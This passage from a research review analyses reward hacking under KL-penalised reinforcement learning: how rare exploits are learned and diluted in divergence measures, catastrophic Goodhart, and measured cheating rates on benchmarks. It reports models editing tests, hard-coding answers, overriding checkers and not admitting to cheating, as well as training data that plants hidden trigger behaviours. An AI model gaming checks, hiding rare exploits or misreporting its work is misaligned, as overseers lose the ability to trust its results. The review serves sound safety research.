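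When the training games showed the switch in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning instead cut the small probability that the model had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half. When the switch was less rare, the result depended on the expected number of successful groups, meaning groups with at least one attempt that switched and won. One run in ten learned to switch when about 10 successful groups were expected, half did at 35, and nine in ten did at 80. With four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none of the 90 had learned.

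Using the hammer was the right move, but an algorithm that works only from rewards can't distinguish it from an exploit. If the figure of 35 carried over to the one-in-a-thousand example, even odds would take about 350 million responses. It may well not, since the researchers stress that the threshold is specific to their puzzles and training recipe. For example, runs needed two to three times as many successful groups with a lower learning rate, and about one and a half times as many with a strong KL penalty.

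Reinforcement learning is more likely to pick up an exploit that starts with a higher probability, and an earlier training stage can raise that probability. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which a model has to write an expression that reaches a target number, but can cheat by editing the file that checks the answer or changing the puzzle's numbers. Reinforcement learning alone taught two of eight models to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an honest solution. About 1.2% of the solutions cheated. After that, several of the models learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, cheated in over 96% of its final test responses. When the researchers removed the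 cheating examples before fine-tuning, the same model's rate stayed near zero. But Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, hardly ever cheated even after seeing the examples, so exposure wasn't the only factor.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, also found that the starting rate of hacking only partly predicts how quickly a model learns to hack. Across 325 training runs on programming problems, a model that began with more hacking sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its responses were hacks. Generating more responses per prompt could shorten that time, presumably because the model found the hack sooner. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that larger groups of responses per prompt made learning less likely, but they held the total number of attempts fixed, so larger groups meant fewer groups.

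In one of the *SimHack* environments, the model could pass by satisfying a few visible example tests. At first, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass were fairly common and programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. A pure filter would have kept the ratio between the two the same, so training can amplify a rare exploit beyond what the tilted optimum predicts. But every training problem had these loopholes, so the model had far more chances to find them than it would if only one problem in a thousand had a flaw.

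### Shared parameters

The input-by-input solution assumes that a policy can change its responses to one input without affecting any other, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all inputs. When the set of available policies is limited, maximizing the objective means finding the available policy with the smallest KL divergence to the tilted optimum, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Over many inputs, that divergence is also an average, so a poor fit on rare inputs adds little to it.

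If the exploit in the one-in-a-thousand example also appears on ordinary inputs, it scores no better or worse there than other responses. Once it appears in about one in 400 ordinary responses, the penalty for the extra divergence cancels the policy's entire gain on the rare inputs. Concentrating optimization on the exploitable inputs therefore gives a net gain only if the model can distinguish them from the rest fairly reliably.

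Li and colleagues tested how an exploit is affected when many problems share it, in a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the right answer to each problem and one wrong answer. In some conditions each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others many problems shared the same one. The total number of errors in the checker was the same in every condition.

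Before reinforcement learning, the accepted wrong answer made up about 13% of rewarded responses. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training cut that share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64, the share ended at 16% on average, though runs varied widely. With sampled GRPO instead of exact gradients, the share fell by 10 percentage points in the first case and rose by 66 in the second. The share rose instead of falling once the wrong answer worked on roughly 27% of the problems.

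Training raises the probability of a wrong answer on every problem that accepts it and lowers it on every problem that rejects it, and all of these updates change the same parameters. The researchers confirmed this by giving each problem its own copy of the network, after which the number of problems that shared a wrong answer made almost no difference.

This is the best direct evidence against localized pressure arising from training, but such pressure could still arise in several ways. Inputs that reject a wrong answer push against it only weakly if the model seldom gives that answer there. Training on ordinary inputs might therefore do little to suppress an exploit that depends on something recognizable, such as permission to edit a test file. At the two highest learning rates with the standard optimizer, training amplified even the wrong answers that worked on only one problem, although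 accuracy in that condition also collapsed. With a strong KL penalty (β = 0.3), the share of one-problem wrong answers stayed at its starting level instead of falling, and accuracy dropped from 98% to 82%. The penalty had pulled the model back towards the input-by-input optimum, which preserves the reference model's mix of right and wrong answers.

Li and colleagues used a network with about 100,000 parameters that gave two-digit answers. The rarest exploit they tested worked on 1 input in 64. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a full-sized language model, let alone with an exploit that works on only 1 input in 1,000.

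### Habits learned on common inputs

Sharing can also spread an exploit to inputs where training never sampled it. In the puzzle experiments, most runs learned to switch tools for all nine test rules or for none. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a particular rule during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Practice on the other rules had apparently taught it a general habit of switching tools after repeated failures. If exploits spread the same way, a model can learn one on a rare input without 35 successful groups from that input.

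Cheating learned on one task can carry over to another. Khalifa and colleagues took models that had learned to cheat on the arithmetic puzzle and gave them HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems. Among solutions from Qwen3-8B that passed the visible tests, 3% were hacks after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the two stages together raised the rate from 4% to 41%. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had taught the models to override the puzzle's checking function, but on HumanEval the models hard-coded the answers to visible tests. They apparently carried over a readiness to exploit tests rather than one specific trick.

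Deng and colleagues built this kind of spread into their simulator, which estimates how much hacking on one training prompt raises the hacking rate on others. Some prompts influenced others much more than expected from their own hacking rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models on identical tasks and found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers first trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to have good character, then applied reinforcement learning in exploitable programming environments. The character training did not prevent reward hacking on separate programming tasks.

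A habit this broad would normally raise the average divergence on the training prompts, where exploitable tasks are common, but an average measured on other inputs can hide it. Suppose that exploitable programming tasks make up 20% of the training prompts but only 0.1% of users' messages, and that the policy has 9.2 nats of divergence on each of them. They add 1.84 nats to the average over training prompts and 0.009 nats to the average over users' messages. Finding the exploit in this case doesn't depend on a rare event, because exploitable tasks come up often in training. The pressure is concentrated on rare inputs only in the sense that users seldom send such tasks.

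This route looks more plausible than discovering an exploit on inputs that are also rare in training, because it requires only transfer between tasks, which several experiments have found. Those experiments report how often models hack, but not how far they diverge from the reference on each input, so they don't show how much of the average divergence would come from the exploitable tasks.

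## Concentration inside a response and across repeated samples

Knowing D(x) for every input would expose a policy like the one in the 1% example. But D(x) is an average over all the responses the policy could give to x, and each response combines hundreds or thousands of token choices. A decisive change at one token can look negligible when developers divide the response's total divergence by its length. An extreme response that appears once in a thousand samples can leave D(x) close to zero.

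### The sum over tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Averaging the log ratio over the policy's responses then gives

D(x) = E[d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T],

where T is the length of the response and d_t is the per-token divergence at position t, after text that the policy itself wrote.

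Suppose a coding agent reaches a point where it can either fix a program or edit the test that the program fails. The reference edits the test one time in 100, and the trained policy edits it every time. Everywhere else the two models give identical probabilities. D(x) is then ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and all of it comes from the token that commits the agent to the edit. If the response is 1,000 tokens long, the mean per token is 0.0046 nats. A policy that shifted 1,000 even choices between two tokens to 55–45 would have about the same mean.

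The reference model rarely starts the edit, but once the edit has begun, it predicts the next tokens just as the policy does. The tokens after that first choice therefore add nothing to the divergence.

If the response were 10,000 tokens long, the mean would fall to 0.00046 nats, though the agent would still edit the test every time. If the agent also met this choice on only 1% of inputs, the mean per token over all inputs would be 0.0000046 nats. Both models are nearly certain of many of the extra tokens, such as the second half of a long word or a closing bracket, so these tokens lower the mean however much training changed the model's behavior elsewhere.

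### Where reasoning training changes a model

*Sparse but Critical*, a 2026 study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured how the changes from reasoning training are distributed across tokens. The team studied two versions of the open model Qwen2.5-32B trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that constrains the updates more tightly. Each trained model wrote 32 responses to every problem in AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics contest. The team then compared the trained model's next-token distribution with the original model's at every position.

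The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given solutions, changed many more positions, so not all fine-tuning produces this sparsity. At most of the unchanged positions, the models' uncertainty about the next token was low. Average divergence was highest at the start of a response, which sets the approach, and rose a little again towards the end, but individual responses had spikes throughout. The tokens at these spikes were often ordinary, and "the" was one of the most frequent, although most occurrences of "the" had hardly changed.

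The changes also became more concentrated as training went on. In a DAPO run on a smaller model, the 95th and 99th percentiles of the divergence grew faster than the lower ones. Tighter limits on training didn't necessarily prevent this. DAPO caps how much credit an update gets for making a token more likely. Lowering that cap from 0.28 to 0.2 meant that fewer positions changed, but the most affected ones changed more.

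These percentages count changed positions but don't show how the KL was divided among them. The team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with an even mixture of the two and averages the two KLs. It cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. If a policy always picks a token that the reference gives a 1% chance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.67 and the KL is 4.6 nats. If that chance is one in a million, they are 0.69 and 13.8. The KL could therefore be even more concentrated than the percentages suggest.

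Most individual changes were modest, though. At positions with a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was already among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL.

### Swapping the changed tokens

The team then tested whether these few positions accounted for the gain in accuracy. One model wrote the response, and wherever the divergence passed a threshold, the other model supplied the next token. After a set number of swaps, the first model finished alone. The counts below include only swaps that changed the token.

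| AIME 2024 experiment | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with SimpleRL tokens | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL model, with original tokens | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Original model, with DAPO tokens | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO model, with original tokens | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

On the 2025 contest, using 13 tokens per response from the SimpleRL model raised the original model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%. The SimpleRL model alone scored 12.7%.

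Because the swaps work in both directions, they are fairly strong evidence that a small share of tokens accounts for most of what training changed. Accuracy rose and fell gradually with the number of swaps, and undoing DAPO's gains took well over 100 of them, so the results don't suggest that a single token was decisive. The original model's substitutes also looked mostly plausible, so a reader would have had trouble picking out the choices that mattered.

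Here the concentrated changes improved the model's mathematics, so sparsity alone is not a sign of harm. It also does not indicate which tokens further training should target. When the team reran DAPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with extra weight on high-divergence tokens, average accuracy on three test sets rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. With the extra weight on low-divergence tokens instead, accuracy rose to 44.9%.

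### A one-time cost for a lasting change

A change in a policy's behavior can also add to the divergence only once and last for as long as the policy acts. Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in 2024. Their reference, the idealized imitator described earlier, is a mixture of all computer programs that could predict what the trusted people will do next. Shorter programs start with more weight, and programs lose weight when they predict badly.

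The proof starts from an event that has never happened before and that a short program can recognize. For every program in the mixture, there is a longer one that behaves identically until the event and then acts to get near-maximal reward. Suppose it takes Δ extra bits to describe the event, the reward, the level of reward to aim for and a general search procedure. Each extra bit halves a program's starting weight, so the longer program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the shorter one's weight. Past data can't change this ratio, because the two programs have made the same predictions. When the event occurs, at least 2^(−Δ) of the mixture's weight is on programs that seek reward, and a policy that acts as they do has a KL divergence from the mixture of at most Δ × ln 2 nats. If the extra instructions took 30 bits, the limit would be about 21 nats in total for the rest of the agent's existence.

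Collecting more data on the trusted people hardly helps. Simple unprecedented events become scarcer as the record grows, so the simplest one takes more bits to describe, but the number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event in the last month of your life with the simplest one in your second month.

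Such a policy could imitate the reference perfectly until the event. Because KL adds up over time, the policy would still have its whole allowance when the event came. The average divergence per step would be exactly zero beforehand. Afterwards, the average would shrink towards zero again as the agent kept acting, even if its every action aimed at maximal reward.

Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even when the reference perfectly copies the trusted people. So they don't conclude that KL is worse than other measures.

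### Silence on a fixed budget

The teacher experiment, in which a chat model learned to say nothing to its student, shows the same pattern on a small scale. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, served as the reference and also wrote the student's lines. The researchers first tried an ordinary per-token penalty, but it either became too small to matter once the agent found a rewarding strategy or was so large that the agent never learned anything. So they instead gave each conversation a fixed KL budget and let the agent set how much of the remainder to use on each token.

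With 20 nats, the teacher used a large part of its divergence budget in the first few turns to establish silence. After that, staying silent added almost no divergence, because Mixtral readily continues a transcript in which the teacher's turns are already empty. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more student replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. This switch also added divergence roughly once. With 10 nats, the budget was too small to change the spacing or make silence certain, but the teacher still used nearly all of it to make silence more likely.

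These conversations ended at 256 tokens. The researchers then retrained the policies on 512-token conversations with the same total KL budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Even so, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens and one of 20 nats over 512 both average 0.039 nats per token, but the 20-nat teacher gave empty replies more often. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about total KL rather than KL per token.

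The experiment supports only part of the theory. It had three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. The theorem is about an imitator that no computer could run, and they consider both Mixtral and their training too weak to test it directly. Their argument also relies on the claim that near-optimal policies are simple *because* they are optimal. The experiment didn't test that step, since silence is a simple policy for unrelated reasons. They call the result bad but not catastrophic.

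### Replies to the theorem

Replies on an online forum mostly concerned the remedy proposed by Cohen and colleagues, keeping the agent near a more cautious imitator. One commenter wrote that this works only until someone wants an AI to do what its overseers couldn't do themselves. Another argued that people can judge unfamiliar results better than unfamiliar behaviour. Someone might reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues partly concede the point, warning that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit a superhuman system.

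Another reply compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make an image classifier fail. Some defences against them examine an image at several resolutions, and the commenter wondered whether a KL penalty could likewise check single tokens, passages and summaries. A summary can't have a larger KL than the full text, but its KL wouldn't be diluted across many tokens. If each conversation were reduced to whether the teacher had stayed silent, a rise in silence from one in 22,000 conversations to nearly all of them would appear as a single divergence of about 10 nats, instead of 0.04 nats per token. It is hard to know which summary to use before anyone has noticed the behaviour, and the commenter had not tested the idea.

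In a thread titled *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a commenter guesses that the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, keeping the text natural but doing little to restrain long-term plans. A model could then write fluent paragraphs that end in blatant reward hacking. This is plausible because KL is summed over tokens, and a plan may depend on only a handful of choices. Given those choices, the text that carries out the plan can be ordinary. But the commenter gives no experiment, and a penalty on total KL does restrain plans that the reference model would almost never begin.

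### Rare extremes among samples from one input

In the examples so far, a policy that always makes a certain choice on an input has a large D(x) if the reference rarely makes that choice. A policy can avoid a large D(x) by making the choice only occasionally, at random.

Kwa and colleagues use an approximation that covers this case. Suppose the policy gives a particular response with a small probability α, the reference gives it with a much smaller probability q, and the policy otherwise copies the reference. Then

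D(x) ≈ α · ln(α/q).

Making the response rarer under the reference increases only the logarithm, while making it rarer under the policy shrinks the whole product. If α is one in a thousand and q is one in a billion, the formula gives 0.014 nats (the exact value is 0.013). The policy has made the response a million times more likely, but the divergence is smaller than that from changing a 50–50 choice to 59–41.

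If a policy behaved like this on every input, D(x) would be 0.013 nats everywhere. Another policy might give such a response every time on one input in a thousand and copy the reference on the rest. Its average divergence would be similar, at 0.021 nats, but its D(x) would be 20.7 nats on the affected inputs. Measuring each input separately would therefore expose the second policy but not the first.

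### How heavy tails make the cost vanish

The theorem that Kwa and colleagues proved about heavy-tailed scores uses policies of the first kind. Write S(t) for the reference's probability of scoring above t. The scores are heavy-tailed if S(t) eventually exceeds e^(−at) for every positive a, however small. The policy raises the probability of scoring above t from S(t) to c/t, where c is any number we like, and leaves the proportions within each group unchanged. Because probability c/t now falls on scores of at least t, the mean rises by roughly c or more. The KL is at most about

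(c/t) · ln(1/S(t)).

If the tail were exponential, with S(t) = e^(−t), the logarithm would equal t and the bound would stay at c at every threshold. Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL falls to zero as t increases. Very high scores are common enough under the reference that producing them about 1/t of the time requires little KL, and each one is large enough to make up for being rare.

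To apply this to a language model, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each complete text by a factor that depends only on its score, then calculate the token probabilities from the result. The per-token divergences sum to the KL of the response, so their average is tiny too.

The danger is that the high scores may come from error rather than true quality. Kwa and colleagues treat a score as the sum of the two. If quality is light-tailed and error is heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference can have an enormous average score while its average quality is no better than the reference's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

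Light tails prevent this failure but don't guarantee good results. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. But they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. They describe a case in which only responses of ordinary quality have errors, and those errors vary more than quality does. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary responses with large errors.

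The theorem also doesn't imply that training will find such a low-KL policy. With the usual penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and KL will both keep growing. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed level. A policy could then raise its score by making its exploits more extreme while either using them less often or letting its other responses get worse. They expect letting other responses get worse to be more effective once scores are large, in which case the exploits wouldn't necessarily become rarer.

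### Are real scores heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one with about 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with about 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, a more realistic reference. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but the researchers judged them consistent with a light tail.

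A sample of 16,000 texts would probably contain none of a kind that appears once in a million, so the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The best one they found scored only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts. This string, described earlier, adds a lot of KL for very little reward, which is the opposite of what the theorem requires. However, the search could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and newer reward models may behave differently.

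The post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* argues that heavy tails are more likely when scores come from the outside world. Agents in physics simulations have exploited bugs to reach values thousands of times higher than normal. Investment returns and personal wealth are also heavy-tailed, so an agent trained to maximize its expected wealth might do best with a policy that has a tiny chance of hacking its bank account.

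An upper limit on scores removes the effect. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a response that the policy gives once in a thousand samples can add at most 0.001 to the mean, so training gains little from it. Inputs still differ in how common near-maximal scores are. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), a paper on choosing among sampled responses, estimates this for each prompt separately. It models the chance of scoring within u of the maximum as about u^(1/κ), and estimates κ from the highest-scoring samples. One response in ten comes within 0.01 of the maximum at κ = 2, and one in 10,000 at κ = 0.5. A policy that always scored that well would need a divergence of at least 2.3 nats on the first prompt and 9.2 on the second, so the same D(x) can mean near-perfect scores on one input and merely good ones on another. The estimate of κ is sensitive to how many samples count as the highest-scoring, because including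 too many lets ordinary responses bias it.

### Whether anyone would notice

A reader of the post objected that developers would surely see such responses, because a policy normally learns a response when training samples and rewards it. A very rare response would need a huge score to change the policy, and huge scores are easy to find. One of the post's writers called this a fair criticism. The post had said it was "impossible" to tell such a policy from the reference by watching its behavior, and the writer changed "impossible" to "difficult".

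The objection is convincing for the training methods the theorem describes. In the earlier example, the reference scores above t with probability 1/t³ and the policy does so with probability 1/t. At t = 1,000, about 1,000 responses in a run of a million would score above 1,000 and nearly all the others would score in single digits, so sorting the log by score would immediately reveal the high scores.

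The same reader described an exception that they considered much more speculative. A model that had worked out how it was scored might produce an extreme response for the first time after training, with no earlier instance in the log. The post's writer replied that the main concern was future training that optimizes better or happens where people can't inspect it, for example inside an agent that simulates situations for itself. The writer saw no particular sign that the field was moving that way.

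Finding outliers by score works only if the extreme responses have unusual scores. When a program marks answers as right or wrong, an exploit that passes gets the same score of 1 as a legitimate solution. Once people are using a model, usually nothing scores its responses, so an observer would have to recognize the rare response from its content.

These failures do not require a scheming model. The post distinguishes them from a treacherous turn, in which an AI understands its situation and waits for a good moment to seize power. The policies in the theorem choose extreme responses at random, at a rate that does not depend on whether the moment is favourable.

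### Giving more weight to extreme responses

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order. As the order approaches 1, the measure becomes KL. KL averages the logarithms of the responses' probability ratios. The order-2 divergence, for example, instead takes the logarithm of the average ratio, so one enormous ratio can dominate the result.

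The reference gives the rare response once in a billion samples and the policy gives it once in a thousand, so the ratio of their probabilities is a million. This response contributes 1,000 to the average ratio over the policy's responses, and all the others together contribute about 1. The order-2 divergence is the logarithm of that average, ln 1,001, or 6.9 nats, compared with a KL of 0.013. If the threshold t in the heavy-tailed example rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the KL falls almost to zero while the order-2 divergence doubles to 13.8. The infinite-order divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio, so limiting it is equivalent to capping the ratios, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests.

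Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits how far the average score can rise, provided that the chance of a score above t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. This condition covers many heavy tails but not power laws such as 1/t³, which shrink more slowly. In their experiments, which included artificially heavy-tailed scores and token strings chosen to fool the reward model, higher orders limited extreme scores better than KL did and kept the training scores in closer agreement with a separate, more trusted score.

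A limit of this kind can restrain a policy during training, but estimating the divergence afterwards from samples can still miss the rare response. If someone draws 100 responses to an input, there is a 90% chance that none of them is the one-in-a-thousand response. The estimates of KL and of the order-2 divergence would then both be about −0.001 nats.

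## Observed cases: low overall rates, high rates on particular tasks

Reward hacking is often easier to catch than that one-in-a-thousand response, because much of the hacking evaluators have found is common on particular tasks, even when it is rare on others.

### METR's tests of o3

In June 2025 METR, which tests AI models independently of their developers, published results for an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model hacked in 0.7% of runs across HCAST, a large set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, or at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task the model hacked in every run.

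A model could produce the 0.7% figure by hacking about once in 143 runs on each task, or by always hacking on one task in 143 and never on the rest.

To find hacks, METR searched for abnormally high scores, had a language model review o3's work, and used a classifier. All of these methods can miss hacks, so the true rates may be higher. Searching for high scores can't reveal failed attempts or successful hacks on pass-or-fail tasks, so a person or a model has to read the transcripts to find those.

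The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble with its cybersecurity tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model attempted to cheat at least some of the time. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. Asking the models wasn't a reliable check because they did not consistently admit to cheating, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

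METR suggested three reasons for the gap between HCAST and RE-Bench. The model could see the scoring function on RE-Bench, the tasks there may have been harder, and the scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results) was different. Because all three differed, METR's comparison can't separate their effects.

Later experiments changed two of these factors one at a time. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* includes harder versions of its tasks that require more honest work but offer the same exploits. None of the 13 models hacked less on the harder versions, and o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Two Claude models that never hacked on the standard tasks did so 1.2% and 1.8% of the time on the harder ones, although neither rise is statistically significant alone. In a separate test, protecting the scoring process and restricting which files the agents could read, among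 other changes, reduced the average hacking rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of task success.

Difficulty and access to the scoring therefore both seem to matter. Neither change produced close to a 43-fold difference, but METR's two sets of tasks may differ much more in both respects.

METR also tested whether different instructions would stop the hacking, with 20 runs for each version of the prompt. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the results:

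| Instruction added to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs, the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs, so the test can't establish whether any of the instructions helped. (A 95% confidence interval for 14 hacks in 20 runs goes from 46% to 88%.) The test does show that the high rate did not depend on one wording. If hacking is concentrated on a region of inputs, that region includes all five prompts.

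### Rates by task in later evaluations

Several newer evaluations report separate rates for different kinds of task. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, with test files they could read and edit. In nine ambiguous problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Developers publish some comparable figures in system cards, their reports on a model's abilities and safety. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists rates on coding and computer-use tasks that are impossible to solve honestly.

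| Evaluation | Model | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 tests | Early o3 | 0.7% on HCAST | 100% on one RE-Bench task |
| Gabor and colleagues | GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex | 0.7% on clear problems | 44.4% on ambiguous problems |
| *BAITBENCH* | Seven agents combined | 16.3% on data with no signal to learn | 82.5% on data with overlapping entities |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% on computer use | 37.5% on coding |
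| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | o3 | 7.5% on data pipelines | 14.5% on performance optimization |

GPT-5 hard-coded the outputs that the tests expected, instead of solving the problem, on one of the 145 clear problems and four of the nine ambiguous ones. Its hard-coding rate over all 154 problems was 3.2%, but four of the five cases came from the ambiguous problems, which made up only 6% of the total. An ambiguous problem could be nearly impossible to pass honestly, and Gabor and colleagues consider it debatable what an agent should do with one.

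However, the overall rate can be high. In *BAITBENCH*, evaluators judged 57.1% of the submissions to be reward hacking, and the rate was still 47.9% on the largest datasets. The differences between tasks can also be modest. On *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, o3's highest rate was only about twice its lowest, and even that is weak evidence of a difference because each task family had only ten instances.

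Claude Opus 4.6's hacking rate varies widely across several of these sources. It was 76.1% on *BAITBENCH*, 45.0% on the impossible coding problems and 24.0% on the impossible computer-use tasks. Rogero also cites a METR report in which the model tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on early versions of a set of tasks called MirrorCode. Part of this variation must come from the evaluators, who define and detect hacking differently. Still, a single hacking rate for Opus 4.6 would mean little without specifying the tasks it was measured on.

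Hacking seems to be more severe on longer tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) measured severity as a gap in percentage points. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks that required under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks that required over 25,000. The average gap also grew with program size, although some small tasks were difficult too. On *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, hacking rates rose sharply when a chain of tasks reached five steps, and the fifth step was the first that agents couldn't check for themselves. In another set of 20 coding tasks, *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that cheating attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems.

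In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. Discarding the runs with cheating attempts left no data for several long tasks, so every run on those tasks must have included an attempt. The cheating made the main result, an estimate of the model's time horizon, nearly meaningless. The time horizon is the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

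Tempting tasks are far more common in test suites like these than in ordinary use. Rogero also cites an analysis of real users' coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce. Transluce looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened the monitoring of their work, and classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe cases. This figure is also an average, taken over whatever mix of tasks those users brought.

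### Eight settings, before and after training

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares settings more systematically. Specification gaming is another name for reward hacking, though some researchers use the term more broadly. The paper introduces eight settings, most of them outside programming. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service agent could improve its ratings by offering the feedback link less often to angry customers.

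Every leading model in the study gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. On average, rates were highest on the sales task, on multiple-choice questions that revealed which wrong answer would score well, and on easy programming problems with one incorrect test. The ranking of the settings differed between models.

Here the easy programming problems produced more gaming than the hard ones, which looks like the opposite of the pattern on other benchmarks. The scoring may explain this, because a run counted as gaming only if the program passed every test, including the incorrect one. A model that can't solve a hard problem will usually fail some of the correct tests too.

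The same instructions also reduced gaming more on some tasks than on others. When the researchers told models not to use the specific exploit, gaming fell almost to zero in the sales task but much less on the programming problems. Giving models permission to skip an impossible item in a data-entry task cut the rate to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still gamed the task 7% of the time. Permission to give up worked less well on programming.

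None of these differences proves that training put more pressure on some tasks than on others. A model that was equally ready to hack everywhere would still hack only where it could find an exploit. To separate the model's readiness to hack from the availability of exploits, researchers need rates for the same tasks before and after training.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report such rates for four pairs of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The second model in each pair is the first after further training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the second model gamed its tasks more often, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. Averaged over models, the relative increase was 301% in the programming and data-entry settings and 43% in the others. The researchers suggest this may be because much of the training took place in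 programming environments. Some of the earlier models also made too little progress in complicated settings to game them at all, which would make the increase there look larger.

The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and the reinforcement-trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on *Reward Hacking Benchmark* looks more even across tasks. Their overall rates were 0.6% and 13.9%, and the difference was between 12 and 15 percentage points in all four task families. The two models share a base model but differ in all their later training, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

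Reinforcement learning may teach a general tendency to hack on technical tasks that carries over only weakly to other work, which would explain these results. This would be the kind of transfer described earlier, where a habit learned on common training tasks looks localized to users because they seldom send such tasks. The results give little evidence of separate exploits on scattered, rare inputs, but these evaluations group tasks into a few broad categories and would probably miss such exploits.

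### Behaviour tied to a trigger

Some models behave differently only when an input contains a particular feature, called a trigger, such as a name or a phrase. This differs from reward hacking because the trigger need not offer a way to score higher.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026) fine-tuned small open models on data that linked a trait to a trigger. One model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned a certain name and to none of the control prompts. Another adopted a 19th-century persona in about 72% of its responses to prompts with the trigger name, but rarely in responses to prompts with a different name.

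The main finding is that training examples with little or no effect on their own could produce a trigger-dependent trait when mixed with clean, contrasting examples. A developer who tests one batch of training data by itself might therefore judge it harmless and still end up with a model that has a hidden trigger.

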